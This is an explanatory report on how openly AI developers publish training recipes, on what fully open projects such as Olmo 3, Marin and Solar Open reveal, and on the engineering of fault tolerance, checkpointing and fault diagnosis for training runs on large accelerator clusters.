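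The post-training environments in the last row are the tasks a model trains on during reinforcement learning, together with the software that scores its answers.

DeepSeek discloses its architecture in the most detail, but outsiders gain more from the training schedule and engineering methods, which they can't work out from the weights file.

The pretraining data remains the largest gap. The V3 report says only that DeepSeek raised the share of mathematics and code and covered more languages. The R1 report adds that the data consisted of ordinary web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English, and that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it included those answers unintentionally.

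A specific statement about data can be hard to use without proportions. DeepSeek says it prioritized scientific papers and technical reports when it collected long documents for V4. This need not conflict with Hugging Face's doubts about scientific papers, since V4 is enormous and DeepSeek wanted it to handle very long texts. But an outside team that doesn't know what share of V4's data the papers made up would have to run its own ablations to find a suitable share.

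### Whether a report is enough

The real test of a report is whether outsiders can follow it. DeepSeek-V3's architecture has passed, since Moonshot AI based Kimi K2 on it. Moonshot AI was already an experienced developer, though, so this shows that a strong team can save some architecture research, not that a newcomer could train a comparable model.

DeepSeek applied its R1-Zero method to Qwen-32B, a model from Alibaba, and used R1's outputs to train six smaller models based on Qwen and Llama. It kept the core method the same but changed the settings. For the six smaller models, the initial learning rate (which controls how far each training step changes the weights) ranged from 0.0001 for the smallest to 0.00002 for the largest. DeepSeek lists all six values but doesn't explain how it chose them, so a team working with another model would have to run trials to find a suitable rate.

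Outside teams, including the Open-R1 project, have also tried to reproduce R1. They can download V3's base model instead of repeating its pretraining, but they still need to collect or write tens of thousands of questions, build the programs that mark the answers, write or adapt software for reinforcement learning, and produce the readable starting examples. For DeepSeek's examples, annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style, a model imitated these rewrites to produce more, and people then checked the results. The report describes what the annotators aimed for, but how to judge whether a particular piece of reasoning is good enough is harder to convey in writing.

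Scale is another obstacle. Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800s. A server with eight of these chips would need nearly a year and a half to supply the same accelerator-hours, so a small team has to work with a much smaller model. If that model gets better at reasoning, the team has shown that the published method works at that size, but not that it could run the method on a model with 671 billion weights, where the software and the stability of training are harder to manage. If the model does not get better, the cause could be something DeepSeek left out, a mistake by the team, or the size of the model.

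*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) post-trains the released V4 models on Huawei's Ascend hardware. Post-training a released model is a weaker test of a report because it skips pretraining.

### How much other developers disclose

DeepSeek's openness is not typical. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 included test results but almost no information about how to build the model. OpenAI declined to describe its architecture, hardware, training data or training method.

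*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests that developers of large general-purpose models have become less open since 2024. Their average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies tended to publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but gave limited information about their methods and made their results hard to reproduce. The five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, ranked in the middle. The paper suggests that large companies probably want to avoid very low rankings but have little reason to be highly transparent.

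The index is an imperfect measure of the know-how barrier. It covers much besides training recipes, so a company could lose points without becoming more secretive about how it trains models. The average also depends on which companies the index includes each year. Still, a fall of 18 points is hard to reconcile with developers in general becoming more open. The pattern of publishing results but not methods would also keep outsiders from learning how to train models.

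Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that, according to Mozilla, the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires. The ten points Mozilla lists from that definition cover source code and licences and do not mention data, so the requirement depends on Mozilla's interpretation. The missing data recipes match the gap in DeepSeek's reports.

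Not every open model withholds its training data and code. Mozilla's introduction mentions a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model. Lambert (2026), in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, recommends the reports on Pythia and three generations of OLMo, all fully open models, to readers who want to see how well researchers understand language models.

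## Fully open training projects and open training software

Developers write technical reports after a training run, when they already know which choices worked. A fully open project also publishes materials from the run itself, including the training text, code, logs and intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has done this since its first OLMo model. According to *OLMo* (2024), it released more than 500 checkpoints, every measurement it logged, and tools that show which text the model processed at each step. An outsider who notices a jump in the model's error can look up the text processed just before it, load the last checkpoint before the jump and rerun that part of the training.

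Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, in sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the accompanying release, which includes the data for every stage, the training and evaluation code, the logs and all the checkpoints. For pretraining, Ai2 published both the mix of 5.9 trillion tokens and the pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens it was drawn from. Readers can therefore calculate the proportions of the pretraining mix, which are the largest omission from DeepSeek's reports.

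### What Ai2's records add

Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 H100 accelerators. Pretraining took 47 of those days, including crashes and restarts. Post-training took nine, partly because the team had no theory for choosing the right settings and had to try several. For the first step, it ran four learning rates in parallel for 36 hours, each on 256 accelerators, then spent 12 hours evaluating and combining the results. Training on preferences should have taken 18 hours, but took several days because the cluster was unstable. At $2 per accelerator-hour, the 56 days cost $2.75 million. This figure leaves out most of the research, because Ai2 worked out the recipe on models of 7 billion weights or fewer.

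The records also include small unplanned changes. For the 7-billion-weight model, Ai2 lowered the learning rate along a curve meant to last 5 trillion tokens, then stretched the second half to cover all 5.93 trillion tokens in the mix. For the larger model, it set the curve for 5.93 trillion tokens but stopped training at 5.5 trillion. Neither change matters much, but a newcomer who knows about them will worry less about departing from a plan.

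The evaluation methods are probably more useful. A small trial model gets nearly every hard mathematics problem wrong whatever its design, so its score doesn't show which designs are better. Ettinger and colleagues instead measure how much probability the model gives to the correct answer, taking the negative logarithm and dividing by the answer's length in bytes. Suppose two designs both fail a problem with a four-byte answer, but one gives the correct answer a probability of 1 in 1,024 and the other 1 in 65,536. The first needs 10 bits, or 2.5 per byte, and the second needs 16 bits, or 4 per byte, so the first looks better even though both scored zero. The team compared 25 of Ai2's own small models and 70 open-weight models from other developers to find out which tests give a useful signal at which model size.

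Ai2 has since released Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-weight model that mixes attention with a different kind of layer. Ai2's *OLMo Hybrid 7B* page includes the command that launches pretraining, and a user can change the learning rate by adding a few words to that command. On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights, along with checkpoints that researchers can branch from to try a different recipe. Someone with a few accelerators can use these for some of the inexpensive practice that builds judgement about training. Neither release is larger than Olmo 3, so they add more detail than scale to Ai2's published record.

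### A run in public

Marin, a project that began at Stanford University and now belongs to the non-profit Open Athena, publishes its work while a run is still going. In August 2026 it began training a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion weights, of which 23 billion are active for each token. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) links to the public pages where the team posted the architecture, the data and the error it expected the finished model to have. Anyone could watch the run on a dashboard. Predicting the error tests the team's know-how, since a team that does not understand how its recipe behaves at larger sizes will usually get the prediction wrong. Marin's previous large run, with 129 billion weights, finished within 1% of the error the team had predicted.

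Marin had ten full-time staff at the time, up from one a year earlier. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife donated the computing power, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Ten people is more than the two or three that Hugging Face thought could pretrain a model like Llama 3, but still a small team for a model of this size.

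Pretraining ended on 5 November, after 18 trillion tokens and nearly four weeks before the date Open Athena had announced. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, sets out the experiments and judgement calls behind the design. He also gives a formula for the learning rate, which Marin fitted to its earlier experiments:

learning rate = 0.0876 × *T*<sup>−0.346</sup> × *W*<sup>−0.345</sup> × √*B*

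Here *T* is the number of tokens in the run, *W* is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside it) and *B* is the number of tokens processed per weight update. With 18 trillion tokens, a width of 6,144 and 46.1 million tokens per update, the formula gives about 0.00076. Marin uses this rate for a few parts of the model and 13/3 times this rate, about 0.0033, for most of the weights. A team can use Marin's formula to calculate a starting value for a model that nobody has trained, which is not possible with DeepSeek's unexplained list of learning rates. However, the formula may fail for models far from the sizes Marin tested.

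Other projects publish less than Marin but more than a technical report. Apertus, the Swiss national model, has 70 billion weights, and its developers trained it on up to 4,096 accelerators of a public supercomputer. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on 384 accelerators and published the data mix, the code and the playbook. Meta's OPT-175B, from 2022, is an early example. Meta released the log its engineers kept during the run, but not the training data.

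| Project | Largest model (weights) | Accelerators | Published besides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, 2022 | 175 billion | 992 | Code and a log of the run |
| SmolLM3, 2025 | 3 billion | 384 | Data mix, code and the playbook |
| Apertus, 2025 | 70 billion | Up to 4,096 | Data and code |
| Olmo 3, 2025 | 32 billion | 1,024 | Data, code, logs and checkpoints |
| Marin 535B, 2026 | 535 billion, 23 billion active | 704 to 792 | Recipe, code, logs and experiments, during the run |

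The figure for Marin comes from Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), a Chinese news article that puts the cluster at 11 racks of 72 accelerators. Marin can count on only 64 working accelerators per rack, for a total of 704. The project's own figures are consistent with 11 racks, because Marin gives each rack 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, and 11 racks would process 46.1 million tokens per update, the number Dial gives.

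### How good the open models are

Ettinger and colleagues compared an updated version of their largest model, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, with other open models. It scored higher than Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 32B on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition (78.1% to 70.9%) but lower on LiveCodeBench, a coding test (83.3% to 90.2%), and on graduate-level science questions (57.5% to 67.3%). On the 2024 AIME it scored 80.6%, slightly above the 79.8% that DeepSeek had reported nearly a year earlier for R1, which has about twenty times as many weights. This comparison is only rough, because the 2024 AIME questions had been public for almost two years and may have found their way into training data. Still, it suggests that by the end of 2025 a fully open recipe could match a leading open-weight model from the start of the year in mathematics. Ettinger and colleagues did not include the best closed models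 in their comparison.

More chips did not guarantee a better model. On Ai2's mathematics tests for base models, Apertus 70B scored 39.7 and Olmo 3 32B scored 61.9, although Apertus is more than twice as large. Apertus's developers wanted it to cover a very large number of languages, which English tests do not measure, and Ai2, which developed Olmo 3, chose the tests. But both teams had enough computing power, so data and method probably explain more of the gap than computing power does.

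Marin estimates that Snowball, its 67-billion-weight model, is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size (Feuer, 2026, *Post-Training in the Open*). Open-weight models trail the closed frontier, so Snowball's full lag is longer. But Marin is learning quickly. Snowball's base model beat Marin's earlier 32-billion-weight model on the tests chosen for the earlier model's launch, using a tenth of the arithmetic.

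Feuer thinks open projects are furthest behind in post-training. The public software for reinforcement learning is immature next to what the leading laboratories use, and there is very little good public data for it. Other new companies buy closed datasets from brokers and hire large engineering teams to build private software. Marin built a fully open version instead and says all the information needed to reproduce Snowball is on GitHub and Discord, a chat service. Newcomers may find notes spread over two websites harder to follow than a report.

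The best evidence that outsiders can use a complete record comes from Google. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) retrained Olmo 3's smaller model from scratch with Google's own chips and MaxText software, instead of the Nvidia chips and PyTorch code that Ai2 had used. Their model matched the original's error curve and its results on tests that used text outside the training data. The researchers chose Olmo 3 partly because Ai2 had published everything, which gave them an independent reference to check against.

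The result does not show that beginners could do the same. Google's engineers are among the most experienced in the world, the post credits the Ai2 team alongside them, and the model has only 7 billion weights.

### Finding faults

The OPT-175B log is valuable because Meta's engineers wrote it for each other while they still did not know what was wrong. The model's error repeatedly shot up and stayed high. The engineers would return to an earlier checkpoint, lower the learning rate and try again, but some restarts failed in the same way. They eventually noticed that the output values of the model's last layer started to grow just before each failure. After that, they chose checkpoints from which those values went on to shrink. Li and colleagues would call this somatic knowledge, but the engineers turned much of it into a rule that another team could follow.

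Hugging Face describes a fault that was harder to see. After a trillion training tokens, SmolLM3 scored worse on tests than the smaller SmolLM2 had at the same point, even though the recipes were nearly the same. Hugging Face listed everything it had changed between the two models and used small runs to narrow down the cause. The fault was in the software that split each layer across several chips. Every chip had used the same random seed to set its starting weights, so parts of the model that should have been unrelated at the start were correlated. The code did not crash, and nothing in the weights file would have revealed the mistake, but readers of Hugging Face's account know to check the seeds.

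A published method can also fail in a new setting. In 2025 the South Korean company Upstage trained Solar Open, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 102 billion weights. According to its *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), Upstage considered balancing the work between experts with only an adjustable bias, as some recent research had proposed. It noticed that DeepSeek, which is known for this bias, had also kept a small penalty for uneven loads. To test whether it needed the penalty, Upstage trained a 10-billion-weight model with the bias alone. The later layers balanced, but the early ones stayed badly uneven. Adjusting the bias in steps of 0.01, 0.001 (DeepSeek's value) or 0.0001 didn't solve the problem, but adding the penalty did. A team that had overlooked the penalty might have discovered the imbalance only in its main run.

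Marin caught a fault in the same way. According to Huxiu, the project first trained four small models, the largest with 27.7 billion weights, to predict how the error would fall as the model grew. In these trials the gradients, the corrections that training calculates for the weights, grew abnormally large, so Marin added a small penalty that stops the model's raw scores for the next token from growing too big. The trials used about 1% of the main run's computing power, much less than a failed run would have used.

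### What the public software does

A few years ago, a team training a large model had to write much of its own software for using thousands of chips together. Teams can now download Nvidia's Megatron-LM (whose reusable parts are called Megatron Core), Microsoft's DeepSpeed, TorchTitan from the developers of PyTorch, or Google's MaxText. These packages handle the difficult work of splitting the model across chips, saving its state and calculating with low-precision numbers.

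The model must be split across chips because training it takes more memory than one chip has. Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, explains that training takes about 16 bytes per weight, including the gradients and the optimiser's records. Marin's 535 billion weights therefore need 8.6 terabytes. One B200 accelerator holds about 0.2 terabytes, so this alone would fill more than 40 chips.

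One solution, fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), stores a slice of every layer on each chip. Just before computing a layer, each chip collects the missing slices from the others, then discards them afterwards. This works with any architecture, but in a mixture of experts it moves many weights that each token doesn't use. Expert parallelism instead keeps every expert on its own chip and sends the tokens there.

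By a rough calculation from Marin's design, expert parallelism needs less than a third of the traffic that FSDP would. Each of the model's 48 layers has about 11 billion expert weights, or 22 gigabytes at two bytes each, and with FSDP every chip would have to collect nearly all of them. With expert parallelism, each chip handles 65,536 tokens and sends each one to eight experts as 3,072 two-byte numbers. That is 3.2 gigabytes out and the same amount back. Chips also don't have to hold the collected weights in memory, which allowed Marin to increase the model from a planned 360 billion weights to 535 billion.

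In Marin's version of expert parallelism, each expert had room for a fixed number of tokens, and the software dropped 3.4% of the assignments because the chosen expert was full. Two experts process every token, which makes these losses less harmful. Marin tried ready-made code first. According to Huxiu, it wrote its own because the software it used had no mature version of expert parallelism for Nvidia chips.

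Upstage reached the opposite conclusion for a model a fifth of the size, finding that expert parallelism was no better than plain FSDP on 480 B200s. Public software supports both methods, but a team still has to measure which one suits its model and network.

Saving the state of a training run is difficult mainly because every chip holds a different piece, and writing them all to disk can halt training. Ai2's Olmo-core software writes these checkpoints in the background while training continues. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, trained with Olmo-core, used 41% of the arithmetic its chips could in theory perform, and Marin's 535-billion-weight model used 21.5%. The two figures are not directly comparable, and most of the difference probably comes from the architecture, because a mixture of experts like Marin's spends more of its time on communication.

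Low-precision training has quickly gone from a specialist technique to a software feature. In 2024, DeepSeek had to develop its own method for training V3 in 8-bit numbers. A year later, Upstage could get 8-bit support for its new chips from a PyTorch update. Nvidia has since pretrained a 120-billion-weight model in a 4-bit format, according to *Introducing Nemotron 3 Super*. Nvidia says it maintained accuracy and published the datasets and recipes with the weights.

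### Where the software stopped helping Upstage

Upstage tested four training packages. DeepSpeed was stable but slow. Megatron-LM looked promising, but its speed varied, and its code was so large and complex that Upstage found it hard to change and debug. TorchTune, another PyTorch package, was faster than DeepSpeed, but its developers had designed it for adjusting finished models. TorchTitan was more than 50% faster than DeepSpeed and used much less memory. Upstage chose it but ran into problems afterward.

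| What went wrong | Cause | Result of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Each chip worked more slowly at 60 servers than at 16 | Adding up gradients across every server | 26.5% faster |
| Expert layers ran slowly | Extra steps for a feature that Upstage had switched off | 14.5% faster |
| Later calculations ran slowly | The router left numbers in 32-bit format | 13.7% faster |
| The code would not compile for the B200 | Other software did not yet support the chip | 11.3% faster, together with 8-bit support |
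| Gradients became unstable | Too many tokens in one operation | 5.8% faster |
| Training took over 8 hours to start | Every process loaded the whole dataset | 8 minutes to start |

The first problem was that each accelerator slowed down as the cluster grew. On 16 servers, or 128 accelerators, each one processed 5,500 tokens per second. On 60 servers this fell to 4,267, so 3.75 times as many chips did only 2.9 times as much work. (These must be speeds per accelerator, because at the 7,200 that Upstage finally reached, 480 accelerators would process its 19.7 trillion tokens in 66 days, which fits its three-month plan.) Upstage divided the cluster into six groups of ten servers. Chips within a group shared slices of the model, and only the gradients had to cross between groups. This brought the speed back up to 5,400. TorchTitan already included the method, so Upstage only had to diagnose the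 problem and choose a suitable group size.

The 13.7% gain came from fixing a small oversight. The router switched to 32-bit numbers for one numerically sensitive step and did not switch back, so the matrix calculations that followed also ran in 32 bits. The model still trained correctly, but more slowly. No error message appeared, so someone had to ask why the chips were slower than they should be.

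Upstage says PyTorch has since fixed the needless expert steps, the compilation failures and the unstable gradients, so the next team to use those chips will not run into them. Upstage's report gives the causes and fixes for most of these problems but leaves out most of the wrong guesses, so it is less helpful than the OPT log for learning how to find new faults.

Upstage's table of improvements lists six gains, each reported relative to the previous step. Together they should have doubled the speed, but it rose by 80%, from 4,000 to 7,200. Upstage may have measured some of the gains against other baselines.

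Lablup, the company whose software managed the cluster, recounts these problems in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). It took its numbers from Upstage's report, so the matching figures are not independent confirmation. Lablup also describes the router fault as a cause of unstable performance, whereas Upstage describes only lost speed.

Lablup describes a storage bottleneck that appeared only when the team used 60 servers, after tests on two to four had gone smoothly. Five organisations shared their monitoring data to find the cause, and Lablup thinks none of them could have isolated it alone. Public training software could not have revealed the fault in advance, because it depended on how many machines were reading from that storage system at once. Slow starts can also add up to a long delay. Lablup counted 224 training sessions across multiple servers in 73 days. If each had taken eight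 hours to start and they had run one after another, startup alone would have taken more than 73 days. Not every session used the whole cluster, so some could have overlapped, but the team clearly could not have worked with starts that slow.

Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 250 billion weights that started with only 5.69 billion from its predecessor, Solar Open. Those were under 6% of the older model's weights. The architecture had changed, and the other weights had to be learned in a full pretraining run. Upstage could still use all its experience of running the cluster, which a thief who copied Solar Open's weights would not have had.

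### Clusters that no open project has used

Apertus used the largest cluster of any of these fully open projects, with up to 4,096 accelerators. Meta trained Llama 3 on as many as 16,384 in 2024, and the *Classified frontier* post puts a frontier run at hundreds of thousands. Even 100,000 would be about 24 times as many as Apertus used. Upstage lost more than a fifth of its speed per chip when it scaled less than fourfold, from 128 accelerators to 480.

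No open project has combined a large cluster with a large mixture of experts either. Apertus used a large cluster to train an ordinary transformer, and Marin uses a mixture of experts but has only about 700 working accelerators. Marin's chips exchange data 18 times faster within a rack than between racks, so its designers tried to keep as much traffic as possible inside each rack. Frontier models may be too large for that. A team whose experts are spread over several racks needs another arrangement, and nobody has published one tested on tens of thousands of chips.

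Ai2 has redesigned its training software, Olmo-core, to train mixtures of experts with up to trillions of weights, and plans to use the new version for the next Olmo (Wiggers, 2026, *Introducing Olmo-core 3*). Software designed for large training runs may still fail in ways its developers did not foresee, as TorchTitan did on Upstage's 60 servers.

Hardware failures are the other large unknown. A team with 1,000 accelerators can restart failed runs by hand, as Ai2 and Meta's OPT engineers often did. Lablup cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 would have a failure about every half hour, too often for people to step in.

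## How teams keep a run going on tens of thousands of accelerators

Most large training runs are synchronous. No accelerator can start the next step until all of them have combined their results, so one that stops or slows down holds up the rest. A single accelerator rarely fails, and *FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the average time between failures at about 80,000 hours, or nine years. At that rate, a cluster of 500 accelerators would have a failure almost every week, and one of 16,000 would have a failure every five hours. The paper gives three hours for a cluster of that size. That is close to what Meta reported for Llama 3, where faults in other parts of the system also interrupted training.

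If each machine's failure rate stays the same, a cluster twice as large stops twice as often. *SPARe* (2026) cites measurements that confirm this for jobs on more than 32 accelerators.

### Kinds of fault

A crash is the easiest fault to handle, because the failing process or machine usually leaves an error message. In a hang, every accelerator stops and waits, and a healthy one may be the first to report a problem. A slow machine raises no error, but the whole run drops to its speed. In silent data corruption, faulty hardware produces a wrong result without an error message, and training continues with it.

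*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists about 55,000 incidents from three months of training jobs on the Chinese company's platform. About 72% had a clear error message, 10% were hangs, and about 1% were slowdowns or invalid numbers. In the remaining 17%, engineers stopped the run on purpose to change the code or data.

Hangs and corruption take up more time than one would expect from these shares. ByteDance usually noticed a crash within about a minute and found its source in 2 to 15 minutes. One hang took more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand, and the team needed over eight hours of stress tests to find accelerators that were corrupting results.

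Slow machines may also matter more than the counts imply. *Holmes* (2025) reports that some steps on clusters of tens of thousands of accelerators took more than twice as long as normal, and that these irregular steps lengthened training more than failures did. *GUARD* points out that standard health checks often miss slow machines because they test whether a machine gives correct results rather than how fast it works.

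### Restarting after a crash

*MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes ByteDance's first system for runs of this size. A monitoring program on each machine regularly sends a status message, called a heartbeat, to a central controller. If a heartbeat fails to arrive or reports an error, the controller pauses the run and has every machine test the speed of its internal links and its links to neighbouring machines. The controller then replaces any machine that fails the tests with a healthy one and resumes from the latest checkpoint.

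MegaScale restarted a training run more than 100 times over several weeks on more than 10,000 accelerators. The system handled over 90% of the faults without human help. Detecting and testing for faults took less than ten minutes on average, and the run regained its lost progress within 15 minutes. Effective training time, the share of clock time in which a run makes real progress, stayed above 90%.

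Engineers had to work out the remaining faults themselves. Some network cards dropped out for a few seconds, and the communication software timed out before they reconnected, so the engineers lengthened the timeout. They later traced the problem to poor connections between cards, cables and switches, and tightened quality control. In another case, training steps gradually took longer even though the computing time in each step stayed the same. A few pieces of code, including the routine that frees unused memory, were running at irregular times on different accelerators and making the others wait.

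The engineers also found that about 0.5% of machines were much slower than the rest. These machines had passed tests on single accelerators, and the problem showed up only on a heat map comparing how long each machine took to do the same work.

Restarting a run can also be slow, because the accelerators must open connections to one another before training can resume. With the public Megatron-LM software, this took 1,047 seconds on 2,048 accelerators. The processes exchanged connection details through a store that handled one request at a time, and ByteDance cut the time to 361 seconds by replacing that store with a faster one. It then got the time under five seconds by removing most of the steps where every process had to wait for all the others. Many of these lessons can be explained in a sentence, and any team can copy both changes from the description.

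### How often to save

A team that saves checkpoints too often wastes time saving, and one that saves too rarely has to repeat more work after each failure. Suppose that saving stops training for *S* minutes, that the run fails every *M* minutes on average, and that the team saves every *T* minutes. Saving takes up a share *S*/*T* of the time. A failure is equally likely at any moment between two checkpoints, so on average it destroys half an interval of work, and failures cost a share *T*/(2*M*). The total is

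share lost = *S*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

The product of the two terms is *S*/(2*M*), whatever interval the team chooses. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so the best interval is the one that makes the two losses equal:

*T* = √(2 × *S* × *M*)

The smallest possible loss is then √(2*S*/*M*). Young derived this rule in 1974, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024). The table applies it to a run that takes one minute to save.

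| Time between failures | Best interval | Lost to saving | Lost to repeated work | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 minutes | 19 minutes | 5.3% | 5.3% | 10.5% |
| 18 minutes | 6 minutes | 16.7% | 16.7% | 33.3% |

Restarts add to these losses. If each one takes ten minutes, restarting takes up about 6% of the time in the first case and more than half in the second. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes almost exactly the second case at Meta, which is why the company developed a way to restart only part of the cluster.

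Slow restarts also lengthen the best interval a little, because a run that spends part of the day restarting fails less often per day. With a restart time of *R*, the interval that keeps the run going for the largest share of the time is *S* + √(*S*<sup>2</sup> + 2*S*(*M* + *R*)). In the second case this gives about 8.5 minutes instead of 6.

Developers use this arithmetic. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), which describes the trillion-weight model Ling-1T, derives the same rule from the number of failures per day and gives an interval of 48 minutes between saves. That interval would suit a run that takes a minute to save and fails about every 19 hours. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) estimates that long jobs on 2,048 to 4,096 accelerators in Meta's research clusters would spend about 90% of their time on effective training, assuming that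 they follow the rule and that saving and restarting each take five minutes.

The rule assumes that failures come at random times, which is only partly true. In *From Detection to Recovery*, Lablup checked this against its records of the Solar Open run. Across 23 abnormal stops, the run lost an average of 0.98 hours of work per stop, close to half of the 2.2 hours between checkpoints in one of its main stages. But when operators stopped the run themselves, they often did so just after a checkpoint and lost only a few minutes, while the run lost two to three hours in some unexpected failures.

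A team can reduce the loss further by saving faster. MegaScale copied the training state from the accelerators to the machines' ordinary memory, which took several seconds, then wrote it to permanent storage in the background. Wan and colleagues tested ByteDance's newer system, ByteRobust, on 16,384 accelerators. Saving a model of 256 billion weights stalled training for 0.02 seconds, compared with 13 seconds for Megatron-LM's ordinary method. For a run that fails every three hours, the rule gives a save interval of about nine minutes and a loss of 5% with the 13-second save. With the 0.02-second save, it gives 21 seconds and 0.2%, so the team can save at practically every step.

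Checkpoints in memory disappear if the machine fails, so ByteRobust sends a copy to another machine that it is unlikely to remove from the run at the same time. Zhao and colleagues take a similar approach and send the copies over the training network, which their four test models used only 1% to 3% of the time. In their test, recovery time fell from about 1,000 seconds to 29, but on only 128 accelerators.

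### Isolating first and diagnosing later

A run can't safely restart until the team knows which machines to remove. ByteRobust removes suspect machines first and diagnoses them after training has resumed, because idling a few healthy machines wastes far less compute than idling the whole cluster.

The system responds to faults in increasingly disruptive steps. It checks the operating system every 2 seconds, the accelerators every 10 and the network every 30, and immediately removes any machine with a clear fault. If the cause is unclear, it stops the run and tests the hardware. If every test passes, it treats the fault as temporary and restarts the run. If training fails again, it goes back to an earlier version of the code, in case the engineers' latest change caused the failure.

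If even that fails, ByteRobust repeats part of the training job on small groups of machines. Suppose one of 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, is faulty. The system first divides them into six groups of four, and the group with machines 12 to 15 fails. It then regroups them by the remainder when their numbers are divided by six, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both groups. Two rounds are enough because, in ByteDance's experience, a case of silent corruption usually involves a single machine.

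Wan and colleagues report that, in 19 jobs on at least 9,600 accelerators, removing a machine after a routine check resolved 32.5% of failures, a simple restart resolved 22.7%, and going back to earlier code resolved 9.2%. Only 1.2% needed the group test. This suggests that a new team could handle most failures with simple methods, though the rarest failures take the longest.

To diagnose hangs, ByteRobust records which function each process is running. Healthy machines mostly show the same pattern, so the system finds the machines that differ and removes the whole group they belong to, which may contain eight machines when only one or two are faulty. In one case, the system removed six machines at once and resumed training. Several days of background tests then showed that two of them had defective accelerators.

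Engineers keep changing the code during a run that lasts for months, so ByteRobust also saves up minor changes and applies them after the next failure, when the run has to stop anyway, or within 24 hours. Changing the code without setting up the machines again took 65 seconds on 16,384 accelerators, compared with 768 seconds for a full restart of the job. ByteRobust keeps enough spare machines ready to cover failures on all but the worst 1% of days, based on past failure rates. For 1,024 machines that meant only four spares. Meta keeps spares ready too, because requesting new machines could take up to five minutes.

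ByteDance used the system for a three-month run on 9,600 accelerators. By the company's own measurement, the running average of effective training time peaked at 97%. It slipped slightly near the end, when engineers introduced code for long texts that caused several failures. The average was also lower in a one-month run of a mixture-of-experts model. Going back to earlier code resolved 11.2% of incidents in that run, compared with 6.9% in the three-month run of an ordinary transformer. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to the custom code that mixtures of experts need, since other developers have already refined the software for ordinary transformers. Public software therefore seems to reduce failures as well as development time, but less so for the designs that frontier developers now favour.

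### Finding the machine that the others are waiting for

Salpekar and colleagues describe a tool that Meta uses to trace hangs. Accelerators belong to several overlapping groups, and each group carries out shared operations such as adding up gradients. The tool collects data from every accelerator every 5 to 20 seconds. When a run hangs, it builds a wait-for graph, which links each unfinished operation to the one holding it up. These links end at an operation that is not waiting for any other, and the tool then builds a second graph of the accelerators in that operation.

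For example, suppose group A is waiting for group B, which is waiting for group C to add up its results. If 63 of the 64 accelerators in group C have joined the calculation, the missing one probably caused the stall, even though every accelerator in A and B has also stopped.

Salpekar and colleagues tested the tool by causing about 1,500 faults in dozens of training jobs, each using hundreds of accelerators. It identified the right server in 97.8% of cases and included it in a short list of candidates in the rest. Meta also reports that the analysis takes under five seconds for jobs on 32,000 or more accelerators, but this doesn't show that the tool is as accurate at that size.

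Teams can use the same data to find slow machines. An accelerator that reaches a shared operation late hardly waits, because the others are already there. The accelerators that spend the least time in shared operations are therefore usually the ones delaying the rest.

Some faults occur inside the shared operation, where ordinary monitoring records only that the operation started. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case at ByteDance in which a defective accelerator froze a whole run without any error message. The job timed out after ten minutes, and the team reproduced the fault only after running a test model on multiple machines for more than six hours. Their tool tracks data as it moves between accelerators. It detected problems within 15 seconds in 90% of cases, but identified the responsible accelerator within 20 seconds in only 60%.

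### Detecting silent data corruption

If one accelerator produces a wrong number, the error can spread to every copy of the model when the accelerators add up their gradients. The next checkpoint may save the damage, and restarting from that checkpoint then brings the error back. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, trace lasting hardware faults to ageing chips and to manufacturing defects that testing misses. In their 7,664 training runs with simulated faults, models withstood infrequent errors, but faults in some circuits and number formats ruined training even at moderate rates.

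Watching the model's error does not reliably catch these faults. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the calculations of two small models at 1% of training steps. A single flip can multiply a number by 65,536. Faults in the part of attention that decides which earlier tokens are relevant barely changed the error at first but left the largest difference at the end of training. Faults elsewhere often caused a visible jump in the error that later faded. Both models had fewer than 140 million weights, so the size of the effect may not carry over to large models.

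Standard hardware tests miss many faulty accelerators. *SDCs in the Wild* reports that synthetic tests at ByteDance miss more than 60% of defective devices. A study of 23 such accelerators found that the faults often develop with age and appear only with particular data. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a machine that had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier runs, because the numbers inside those models were smaller. The developers caught it by comparing hashes (short codes calculated from large blocks of data), and these comparisons also uncovered errors in their own software.

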